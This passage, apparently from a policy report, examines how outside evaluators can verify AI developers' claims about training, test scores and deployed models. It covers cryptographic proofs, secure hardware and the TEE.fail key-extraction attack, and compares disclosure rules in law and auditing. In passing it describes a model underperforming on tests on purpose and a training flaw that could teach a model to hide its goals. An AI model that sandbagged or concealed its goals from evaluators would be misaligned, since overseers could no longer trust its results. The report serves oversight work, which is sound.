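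Repeating enough of the training to catch a false claim takes a lot of computation. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and lies about ten of them. A verifier who repeats 50 random segments, using about 5% of the run's computation, has only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. To reach 95%, it would have to repeat about a quarter of the run. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computation and is based on memorisation. A model does unusually well for a short time on examples it has just been trained on, so the verifier can test each checkpoint on the data that the developer claims to have used just before it. If the model shows no such improvement, it probably wasn't trained on that data.

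Together, these tests can show that the declared data and procedure produced approximately this model, but they are less good at ruling out small additions of undeclared data. Running the same training twice on ordinary chips gives slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a little undeclared data could go undetected. The memorisation test doesn't help much, because the verifier can't test a model on data the verifier doesn't know about. This is a serious gap for training claims. In Redwood Research's scenario about OpenAI's accidental grading, penalising about one attempt in 67,000 could have been enough to teach a model to hide its goals.

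Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reduced this problem by recording how the original run rounded its numbers, so that a second run could match it exactly. They demonstrated this on models with up to 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest current models have many thousands of times more.

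A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the data secret, but it takes much more computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one update of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 updates would take almost three years to prove. Frontier developers would probably accept an overhead of only a few percent, so this kind of proof isn't yet practical for them.

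Even a perfect proof would cover less than evaluators usually want to know. It could show that the developer used the training program it declared, but someone would still have to read that program and notice if it sent the chain of thought to the reward function.

### Running tests inside secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to test a model when the developer won't share the model and the evaluator won't share its questions.

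Both sides first inspect the program that will run the test. The developer then loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the evaluator loads its encrypted questions. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The program runs the test and releases only the results. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that a particular program tested a particular model and produced that score. Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype with Llama 3.1, which Meta had made available for download.

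This would prevent staff at Model M's developer from seeing the questions and training on them, and from misreporting the score. The overhead is also fairly low. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured it at below 7% for most ordinary requests to a language model.

The main drawback is that the evaluator has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. Someone with those keys can forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. An evaluator would be safer running the test on a computer that a third party owns and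 guards.

Secure hardware also doesn't show whether a test is any good. If Model M had learned to score below its true ability, the chip would still sign the misleading score.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues propose a cryptographic alternative that doesn't depend on a chip's secrets. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof short enough to check quickly. The developer proves that the model produced each output on a dataset and packages the proofs into a certificate, so users no longer have to take the benchmark result on trust. Proving the outputs takes most of the computation.

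### Proving which model answered

An evaluator normally cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer later serves to customers. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, addresses this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to one model and then proves that this model produced each response.

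The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file tied to the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) without revealing them. If the provider later changes the weights, they will no longer match the file. When a user sends a prompt, the provider returns the response and a proof that the committed weights produced it. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

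*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the time, storage and computing that FlashProve needs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One advanced graphics chip can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

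That is far too much computing for every customer's request but not for an evaluation. Proving 1,000 answers of that length would take one chip about two and a half hours. A provider could also prove a random sample of its ordinary responses. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, an evaluator who demanded proofs for 300 random responses would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Proving one request in 1,000 would increase the provider's computing by only about 7%. Sampling would work only if the provider couldn't predict which responses the evaluator would choose, and if the model it normally ran did exactly the same arithmetic as the version the proof covered.

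FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and reveals nothing about the weights. But FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match, so a person still has to compare them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* notes that two other methods, splitting the computation among several parties and running it on encrypted data, also add significant overhead.

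For Model M, FlashProve could replace one assumption in the evaluator's attestation, that the released model is the one it tested. The evaluator would record the commitment during its tests, and customers could check later responses against the same commitment. If the developer released a different checkpoint, the proofs would fail. The proofs would not show how the developer trained the model, which models its own staff were using, or whether it had switched off a separate safeguard such as a classifier.

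### Correct calculations on incomplete data

None of these techniques can show that the developer supplied everything relevant. Suppose Model M solved 120 of 400 tasks, or 30%, but the developer removed 40 of the solved tasks before calculating the score. The score would then be 80 out of 360, or 22%. A cryptographic proof would confirm that calculation, and secure hardware could sign the result.

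Commitments made early enough help with part of this problem. If the developer had published a fingerprint of the full task list before the test, the evaluator would notice the 40 missing tasks. A developer could do the same with its agents' logs by making a new fingerprint from each record and the previous fingerprint, and sending the latest one to an outsider every hour. If anyone later deleted or changed a record, the fingerprints would no longer match. In the Hugging Face investigation, this would have exposed later changes to agents' transcripts, but it could not have recovered activity that the logging system never captured.

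To find unrecorded activity, an evaluator needs an independent figure for the developer's total computing capacity. A company's chips can do only so much work in a month, so the evaluator could add up the computing power used by every declared training run, experiment and customer service and compare the sum with the capacity of the data centres. If the declared work accounted for 92% of capacity, the other 8% would have been idle or used for undeclared work. The comparison wouldn't show which, but it would show that any hidden work used at most 8% of capacity. That could still easily be enough for a small fine-tuning run.

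Someone also has to confirm the total amount of compute. Electricity bills and chip purchase records help because other companies hold copies, but an evaluator working inside the developer is better placed to ask why a cluster was busy all weekend when no listed run accounts for it. The compute check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment was about how compute was divided between capabilities and safety, but it would have required some of the same records.

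## What do laws and evaluation standards require?

When Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its compute, METR had no legal right to insist on it. So far, developers have shared information with outside evaluators almost entirely out of goodwill or under contract. Illinois, California, New York and the European Union now have laws on the most capable models, but these mostly govern what developers tell officials and the public, and they do much less for private evaluators such as METR.

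The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

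### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). AVERI, the institute led by Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

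Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year starting January 1, 2028. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

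"Materials" clearly includes documents, but the act doesn't mention staff interviews or use of the model, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a test might have to argue for it. That argument would be reasonable, because the auditor checks compliance with a section of the act that requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If Model M's developer published its 30% score in such a summary, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for the raw results.

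The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the developer's safety policy is any good. Developers define their own thresholds, so a company with a very lenient threshold for automating AI research could follow its policy and get a clean report.

The audit report must describe the method and "the nature of the information reviewed", assess the developer's internal controls, and carry the lead auditor's signature. None of the other laws comes as close to requiring auditors to disclose what they relied on. But an auditor could probably meet the information requirement by writing "internal documents and test results", without identifying which results it had checked.

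The act also requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a vaguer phrase that may matter more. It doesn't name a standard. If the phrase means the standards accountants use, an auditor would have to obtain written representations from management and test the information the company produced. The requirement adds little if it means what AI auditors generally do, because they have no settled practice yet.

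The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may keep its permitted redactions even when officials ask for access to the report. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to hold them sometimes.

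### What counts as a false statement?

California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Earlier drafts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also included audits, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states require large developers to publish "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model, but a developer could comply by reporting that none were involved.

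AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety policies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act use the same words.

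A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". California added this exemption late, when it also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The statement must be reasonable as well as sincere, so a careless mistake can still break the law, much as it can when an executive misleads a financial auditor. If Anthropic had said publicly in February 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers covered all its traffic, a court would have asked whether it was reasonable to say so without checking the human-feedback platforms.

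Incomplete information is harder to punish than false information. A superseded version of New York's law, described by the National Law Review, banned knowingly false or misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the act. The final version also covers careless statements but no longer mentions omissions. A developer that gives an evaluator 50 genuine but carefully selected transcripts has arguably made no false statement, unless it says or implies that they are representative. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking the developer to state in writing how it chose the data and what it left out.

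### Lying to a private evaluator

None of the three laws limits the ban to statements made to officials or the public. Read literally, the ban would cover a false answer on METR's assurance checklist. Changes to New York's law support that reading, since the earlier version applied only to documents produced under the act and the final one applies to any statement. A developer's lawyers could reply that legislators were probably thinking of public statements, because the ban appears among duties to publish documents.

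Whether the law covers a false statement also depends on the statement's subject. A developer's false claim that it monitors all its internal agents is plainly about managing catastrophic risk. The law less clearly covers false claims that the evaluator tested the final checkpoint or that training never graded the chain of thought, because an attorney general would have to show that such a claim misled someone about the risk itself.

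Even if the ban applies, the evaluator can't enforce it. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from a large developer. The attorney general would also have to find out about a false answer given in a private conversation, often under a nondisclosure agreement. The evaluator's own remedies come mainly from its contract and general fraud law. Both usually compensate for financial loss, and an evaluator that takes no payment may have little loss to prove, even if thousands of readers relied on its report.

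A simple way to strengthen the evaluator's position is to have the developer publish its key answers under its own name, for instance in the system card. It would then not matter whether the ban covers private statements, though the answers would still have to concern catastrophic risk or the developer's safety policy for the ban to apply.

Employees who report a false answer have only limited protection. California and Illinois prohibit developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, certain other authorities or suitable people inside the company. Neither state includes outside evaluators among those recipients. An engineer who tells the attorney general about a false checklist answer might therefore be covered, but one who tells METR would have to rely on some other law.

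The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while Illinois and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. Harm to its reputation would probably deter it more.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Another bill in the New York State Senate would have the state regulate "third party verifiers" and update the rules as gaps in verification appear.

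### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has much stricter information requirements, but they apply mainly to requests from the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk (roughly, the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models), Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

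Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Refusing the Commission access to a model carries the same maximum fine. A developer can answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they say.

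Suppose the Commission asked for every transcript of Model M doing research and the developer sent only a favourable selection. Because the law covers "incomplete" information, the Commission could fine the developer even if each transcript was genuine and the developer never claimed to have sent them all. The Commission would still have to discover that some were missing, and for that it would need the same independent lists that a private evaluator does.

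The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An organisation like METR could therefore have access backed by EU law when the Commission appoints it, but would rely on a contract alone when evaluating the same model for the developer.

Another part of the Act shows that legislators can protect private evaluators too. Some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones, need approval from a notified body, a government-authorised assessor that is often a private company. Under Article 99, giving a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This rule avoids most of the problems with the state bans because it specifies who must not be misled and covers omissions. But it doesn't protect an evaluator that a developer invites to test a general-purpose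 model.

Those evaluators appear instead in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

Signatories to the Code with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Evaluators should get adequate access, information and time. The information can include relevant training data and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations; METR had about half that time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Signatories also agree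 not to store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.

The Code has no fines of its own. If a signatory lied to its evaluator, the Commission could treat that as evidence that the company had not met the Act's requirement to evaluate its model properly. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office any available reports by their external evaluators, or explain why they used none. But neither the Act nor the Code requires those reports to distinguish what the evaluator checked from what it accepted without checking.

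### Assurance levels

Voluntary standards deal more directly with reliance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, ranked largely by how much an auditor still has to accept without verifying.

| Level | Access | How the auditor checks | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | API access to several checkpoints, some internal information, written statements about training | Its own tests and a few interviews | The developer's statements are mostly true |
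| 2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Repeats some internal tests and confirms which model customers receive | The samples are representative, and the developer isn't actively deceiving it |
| 3, high | Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring and accounting for compute | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
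| 4, very high | Inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Tamper-evident logs and physical tests of hardware | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level-2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, though they stress that all these figures are very uncertain. They also propose that audit reports state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For Model M, the evaluator's statement would lapse if the developer gave the model new tools that the evaluator had not tested.

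Evaluations don't always fit one level. The length of METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, and its use of interviews and compute figures, suggest level 2. But METR couldn't repeat Anthropic's tests on unreleased models, and repeating tests is one of the main checks at that level. A single rating for the whole assessment would either hide that gap (level 2) or understate what METR learned (level 1). Even an audit that meets level 2 could depend on one unverified answer about training, so readers need to know the level of checking for each claim that the conclusion depends on, as well as the overall level.

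### AEF-1 and other evaluation standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped develop it, has published how it applies the standard when testing models for biological risks. SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one it will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio reports which versions and settings it had access to and for how long. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report and explains how this probably affected its judgement.

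SecureBio controls its own analysis, and no payment can depend on the result. Developers see reports before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These rules would have helped readers of several evaluations, but they mostly concern the evaluator's own tests. SecureBio's account includes no requirement to corroborate what a developer says about training or to list the statements a conclusion depends on. These omissions may matter little when an evaluator reports how well a model answers virology questions, but they matter much more when it vouches that the model isn't hiding what it knows.

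Government institutes have also begun to publish guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in 2026. The document covers third-party evaluators but excludes the interpretation of results, though evaluators often rely on developers' information at that stage. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol only when deciding what its own unusable measurement meant.

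Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and others can replicate it where feasible. An evaluator that followed this proposal would have to disclose its important assumptions, since relying on an unverified claim about training seriously limits an evaluation.

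*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers disclose in their reports what their chemical and biological tests measure, how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions. If developers did this consistently, evaluators would receive much of the information they need to review a developer-run test without negotiating for it.

Accountants could also apply ISAE 3000 to AI developers. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the standard suits AI because it separates the roles of the company responsible for the subject, the party that measures the subject, and the practitioner who gives an opinion. None of the METR evaluations discussed so far was an ISAE 3000 engagement.

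The standard would add some discipline. Besides obtaining written representations, the practitioner must state the criteria and any significant inherent limitations, include an informative summary of the work behind its conclusion, and say whether its assurance is reasonable or limited, which is weaker. But the criteria must be suitable, and a developer's private or vaguely worded threshold for automating AI research might not qualify.

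### The remaining gaps

| Instrument | Must the developer inform the evaluator? | Is false or incomplete information punished? | Must the evaluator report what it relied on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for annual compliance audits from 2028 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; omissions only if misleading | Only the method and the "nature" of the information |
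| California SB 53 | No | As in Illinois, with lower penalties for repeat violations | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | As in Illinois | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission requests it | Yes, including incomplete answers to the Commission | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | No separate penalty | No |
| Assurance levels | Yes, more at each level | No | Yes, as stated assumptions |
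| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The evaluator requests access and reports if it was inadequate | No | Access and methods, but not each accepted claim |
| ISAE 3000 | Yes, as a condition of the engagement | No penalty, but the practitioner may withhold a conclusion | A summary of the work, but not each accepted claim |

These rules only partly cover evaluations before release. Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether a developer followed its policy, but a developer could release several models between audits. The EU Code covers evaluations before release, but only for signatories, and it sets no penalty for misleading the evaluator. An evaluator that spends two weeks with Model M has no right under US state law or the AI Act itself to a truthful and complete answer about training, unless it is working for the Commission.

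Legislators could fill much of this gap by extending the EU's rule on notified bodies to evaluators of general-purpose models. They would have to decide which evaluators qualify, because it would be unreasonable to fine a developer for giving an incomplete answer to just anyone who claims to be an evaluator. One way to decide would be accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues recommend creating for other reasons.

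Evaluators can disclose what they relied on without a new law, because they write their own reports. The instruments in the table don't require them to say whether they checked each claim their conclusions depend on or accepted it without checking. The instruments don't prevent this either, as long as evaluators can describe an accepted claim without revealing the developer's secrets.

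## How should a statement disclose what it took from the developer?

Financial auditing rules differ on whether auditors should tell readers whose work they used. International rules generally keep mentions of other people's work out of the auditor's report, so that one firm is clearly responsible for the whole audit. American rules let an auditor divide responsibility with another firm, as long as the report names that firm and states how much of the audit it did.

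### One responsible firm or two

Under ISA 600 (Revised), the group auditor's report can't mention the firms that audited the subsidiaries unless a law or regulation requires it. ISA 620 sets the same rule for experts the auditor hired, provided the opinion is unmodified (has no qualification or disclaimer). If the law requires a mention, the auditor must add that the mention doesn't reduce the auditor's responsibility. An auditor who modifies an opinion may mention an expert to explain why, but must add the same statement.

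The case for not mentioning other people's work in an audit report is that the signing firm has already decided the work was good enough. If the report mentioned a property valuer or a firm in Brazil, investors might think the signing firm was only passing on their views. The firm might also hope to share the blame for a mistake. An auditor who can't blame anyone else has a strong reason to check the work. Since 2006, an EU directive has similarly made the group auditor fully responsible for the report on a group's accounts.

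The case for disclosure comes from audits in which the lead auditor did not supervise the other firm. CPA Practice Advisor's *Audit Standards* (2022) reports that the PCAOB considers these uncommon. One might arise when a company buys a business late in the year and the lead auditor has no time to take part in that business's audit. If the lead auditor then signed without mentioning the other firm, readers would assume the lead auditor had done or directed the other firm's work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1205*, the older American standard, the lead auditor could choose to mention another firm whenever the part of the company that firm audited was material.

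Under the PCAOB's AS 1206, a lead auditor that divides responsibility for an audit with another firm must name that firm in its report and show the division of responsibility both in the opinion and in the section explaining its basis. The report must also give the size of the other firm's part, for instance as a percentage of total assets or revenue. The model wording includes the sentence "We did not audit the financial statements of B Company", followed by B Company's share of the group and a statement that the opinion on those figures rests solely on the other firm's report. If the other firm qualified its own opinion, the lead auditor should report the qualification unless it is clearly trivial. The lead auditor can still give an unqualified opinion on the whole group, and remains responsible for making sure that someone tested how the group combined its subsidiaries' figures.

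In Parmalat's case, wording like this would have named Grant Thornton as the auditor of a subsidiary that supposedly held 38% of the group's assets in cash. It wouldn't have exposed the forged bank letter, but a careful investor would have known which firm to ask about the cash.

An AI evaluator can't honestly follow the international rule of leaving other people's work out of a report. That rule makes sense when the signing firm could have checked the work and takes responsibility for it. METR had no way to check how OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If METR had left OpenAI's assurances out of its report, METR would have seemed to vouch for facts it knew only from OpenAI.

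The American rule fits better, but not completely. The other audit firm is independent of the company and issues its own report, while a developer answering questions about its own model is the subject of the evaluation. If the evaluator divided responsibility with the developer, the developer would be vouching for itself in part of the evaluation. The evaluator should therefore follow the American rule on disclosure but not divide responsibility, and should treat each mention of the developer as a limit on what the evaluator knows.

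The extent of an evaluator's reliance is also harder to express. If an evaluator accepts one claim out of ten on trust, more than 10% of its conclusion may be unchecked, because the rest may depend on that claim. Telling readers what would happen to the conclusion if the claim were false is more useful than giving a proportion.

### How four other professions do it

When a company is about to be sold, its board often asks an investment bank whether the price is fair to shareholders. FINRA's *SEC Approves New NASD Rule 2290 Regarding Fairness Opinions* (2007) explains that these fairness opinions became common after 1985, when Delaware's Supreme Court held that a board had breached its duty by approving a merger without adequate information. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, regulates the opinions partly because the bank relies heavily on information from the company that hired it.

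FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions* applies when the bank knows or should know that public shareholders will see or hear about its opinion. The bank must disclose whether it independently verified any company information that formed a substantial basis for the opinion, and describe what it verified. If it verified nothing, one blanket sentence saying so is enough. Cooley's *SEC approves FINRA rule 2290 regarding fairness opinions* notes that banks already commonly included such a sentence. An earlier draft of the rule would have required the bank to list each category of information that the company supplied, such as projected earnings, and state whether it had verified any of the information in that category.

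The bank must also disclose any fee that depends on the deal going through, and its paid relationships with either side over the previous two years. METR has a comparable policy of disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest it couldn't resolve.

Actuaries, who estimate costs such as future pensions, get most of their data from clients. Under the American Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23, whoever supplies the data is responsible for its accuracy and completeness. The actuary may rely on the data but must disclose this, and should normally review the data for reasonableness and consistency. An actuary who skips that review must give the reason and describe any resulting limitation. Actuaries don't have to audit the data or look for deliberate falsification, so they are in a similar position to an AI evaluator who assumes good faith. But if the data are too poor to use, the actuary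 must get better data or decline the work.

A duty to explain why something was not verified would be valuable in AI evaluation, because "We did not verify this" could mean that no check exists, that the developer refused to allow one, or that the evaluator ran out of time. A reader should worry more about a refusal than about a check that nobody knows how to do.

Lawyers face the same problem when they write formal opinions for business deals. Suppose a lender wants a lawyer's opinion that a loan won't breach the borrower's existing contracts. The lawyer may rely on a certificate from one of the borrower's officers listing those contracts, and will normally state in the opinion that they took the list from the certificate and didn't investigate it independently. By professional custom, a lawyer can't rely on a certificate that they know to be false or have good reason to doubt. They also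 can't rely on the officer's assertion that the loan breaches none of the contracts, because that is a legal conclusion the lawyer has to reach.

Evaluators should make the same distinction. The developer of Model M can certify which inputs the model's reward function received, but it shouldn't certify that the model isn't hiding its abilities, because that is a large part of what readers want the evaluator to judge.

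The fourth profession gives no conclusion. Under ISRS 4400 (Revised), an international standard for "agreed-upon procedures", an accountant and a client agree on exact steps, such as comparing 50 invoices with delivery records. The accountant then reports what each step found, including every exception, and states that they are giving no opinion or assurance and that more work might have turned up other matters. The client has to acknowledge that the procedures suit its purpose.

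An evaluator could use this format when it has solid findings but can't support a conclusion. The main danger is that readers will draw the conclusion themselves, from procedures the developer helped choose. The evaluator should therefore say who chose each procedure and which procedures it wanted but didn't get.

### How METR marks what it was told

METR's simplest form of disclosure is attribution. When it knows something only from OpenAI, it writes that OpenAI stated it, so readers can see the source alongside the claim. But attribution doesn't show how well supported a claim is. In the Hugging Face investigation, the words "OpenAI stated" fit both the reason for the start date, which METR couldn't check, and the reason for the end date, which Hugging Face's own account supported.

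Qualifications also get separated from conclusions when other people repeat them. The Associated Press report on METR's November assessment, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), opened with the statement that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The qualification that METR's estimate concerned "well specified tasks" came several paragraphs later. This is normal newspaper practice, and the article was accurate as a whole, but someone who read only the first sentence would have come away with a broader claim than METR made. Evaluators should put important qualifications in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that a journalist has to cut them deliberately.

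METR also publishes redaction summaries. Near the top of its pilot report on four companies, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that this had not affected the summary. It also said that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and that it had sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made minor edits in response. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but it put most of it in a footnote.

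METR's approach to risk assessment, published on October 14, 2026, covers what METR can say about redactions. In its November work on Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR had much less freedom to disclose in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. It later wrote that it should not be considered to have audited those models, partly because nondisclosure agreements left it with no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

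METR used its new rights differently in its two November reports. In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR wrote that it had described all the redactions important to its conclusions. In the acceleration assessment, where Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

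METR also told readers that its team had not been unanimous about the main conclusion. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions but didn't endorse it. When readers can't see the evidence, it helps them to know that the conclusion was a contested judgement and that the evaluator did not choose the secrecy.

The table deals with secrecy, though, which is a separate problem from reliance. Whether an evaluator publishes evidence doesn't show whether it checked that evidence.

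| | Readers can see the evidence | Readers can't see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator checked it | Readers can judge the check themselves | Readers depend on the evaluator |
| The evaluator accepted it | Readers depend on the developer | Readers depend on both |

An evaluator should report separately, for each important piece of evidence, whether it checked the evidence and whether readers can see it. For example, METR might rely on a benchmark score that Anthropic measured on an unreleased model and METR did not reproduce. If Anthropic redacts the score, readers have to trust both Anthropic's measurement and METR's analysis. Publishing the score would let readers repeat the analysis, but they would still have only Anthropic's word that the score was right. If METR reran the benchmark, readers would no longer have only Anthropic's word for the score, even if it stayed secret.

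METR came close to this in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of Anthropic's February report. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. It also wrote that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. Without that sentence, a reader could reasonably have assumed that METR had approved the omissions.

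### Evidence or judgement?

Reliance disclosures help readers decide how far to trust an evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers also need the evidence, so that they can depend less on that judgement.

Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and developers' claims on the subject are too general to verify or disprove cleanly. An evaluator that says the risk is acceptable is therefore giving an opinion on an open scientific question. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that these scientists should be able to form their own view on the difficult questions of interpretation from an evaluator's report.

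Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately with competitors for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from faster AI development, could help set standards. And good evaluators would be easier to tell from lenient ones, so a developer would gain less by choosing a lenient one.

That last benefit is the most relevant to attestations. Suppose two evaluators both conclude that a model's risk is low, but one traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them and the other read the developer's slides. Readers can tell which conclusion deserves more trust only by seeing the evidence behind each.

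Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, because their staff is limited and developers need to protect intellectual property. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. METR's acceleration assessment, published about six weeks after Cotra's essay, showed how serious this limit on disclosure can be.

Scientists need more than a bare judgement, as Cotra rightly says, but an insurer or a government official often can't interpret raw evidence and needs someone to draw a conclusion from it. Publishing evidence also doesn't reveal how the developer selected it. If METR had published all of OpenAI's first 285 or so transcripts, scientists could have studied every line without learning that roughly 70% of the attack-related activity was missing. To learn that, they needed the tracing test and a statement of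 what it found. So an evaluator should publish as much evidence as it can and disclose what it accepted from the developer. The disclosure matters more when the developer redacts the evidence, because readers then have little else to rely on.

### A disclosure for Model M

The evaluator of Model M originally wanted to write that "Model M is below the developer's threshold for automating AI research." Suppose it has since done more work. Before testing began, the developer published a danger level of 60% on its 400-task research benchmark, and Model M then solved 120 tasks, or 30%. The evaluator got the results for each task, reran some of the tasks, and asked the developer's head of training to sign the answers about training. It also ran 60 software tasks of its own, and Model M completed nine.

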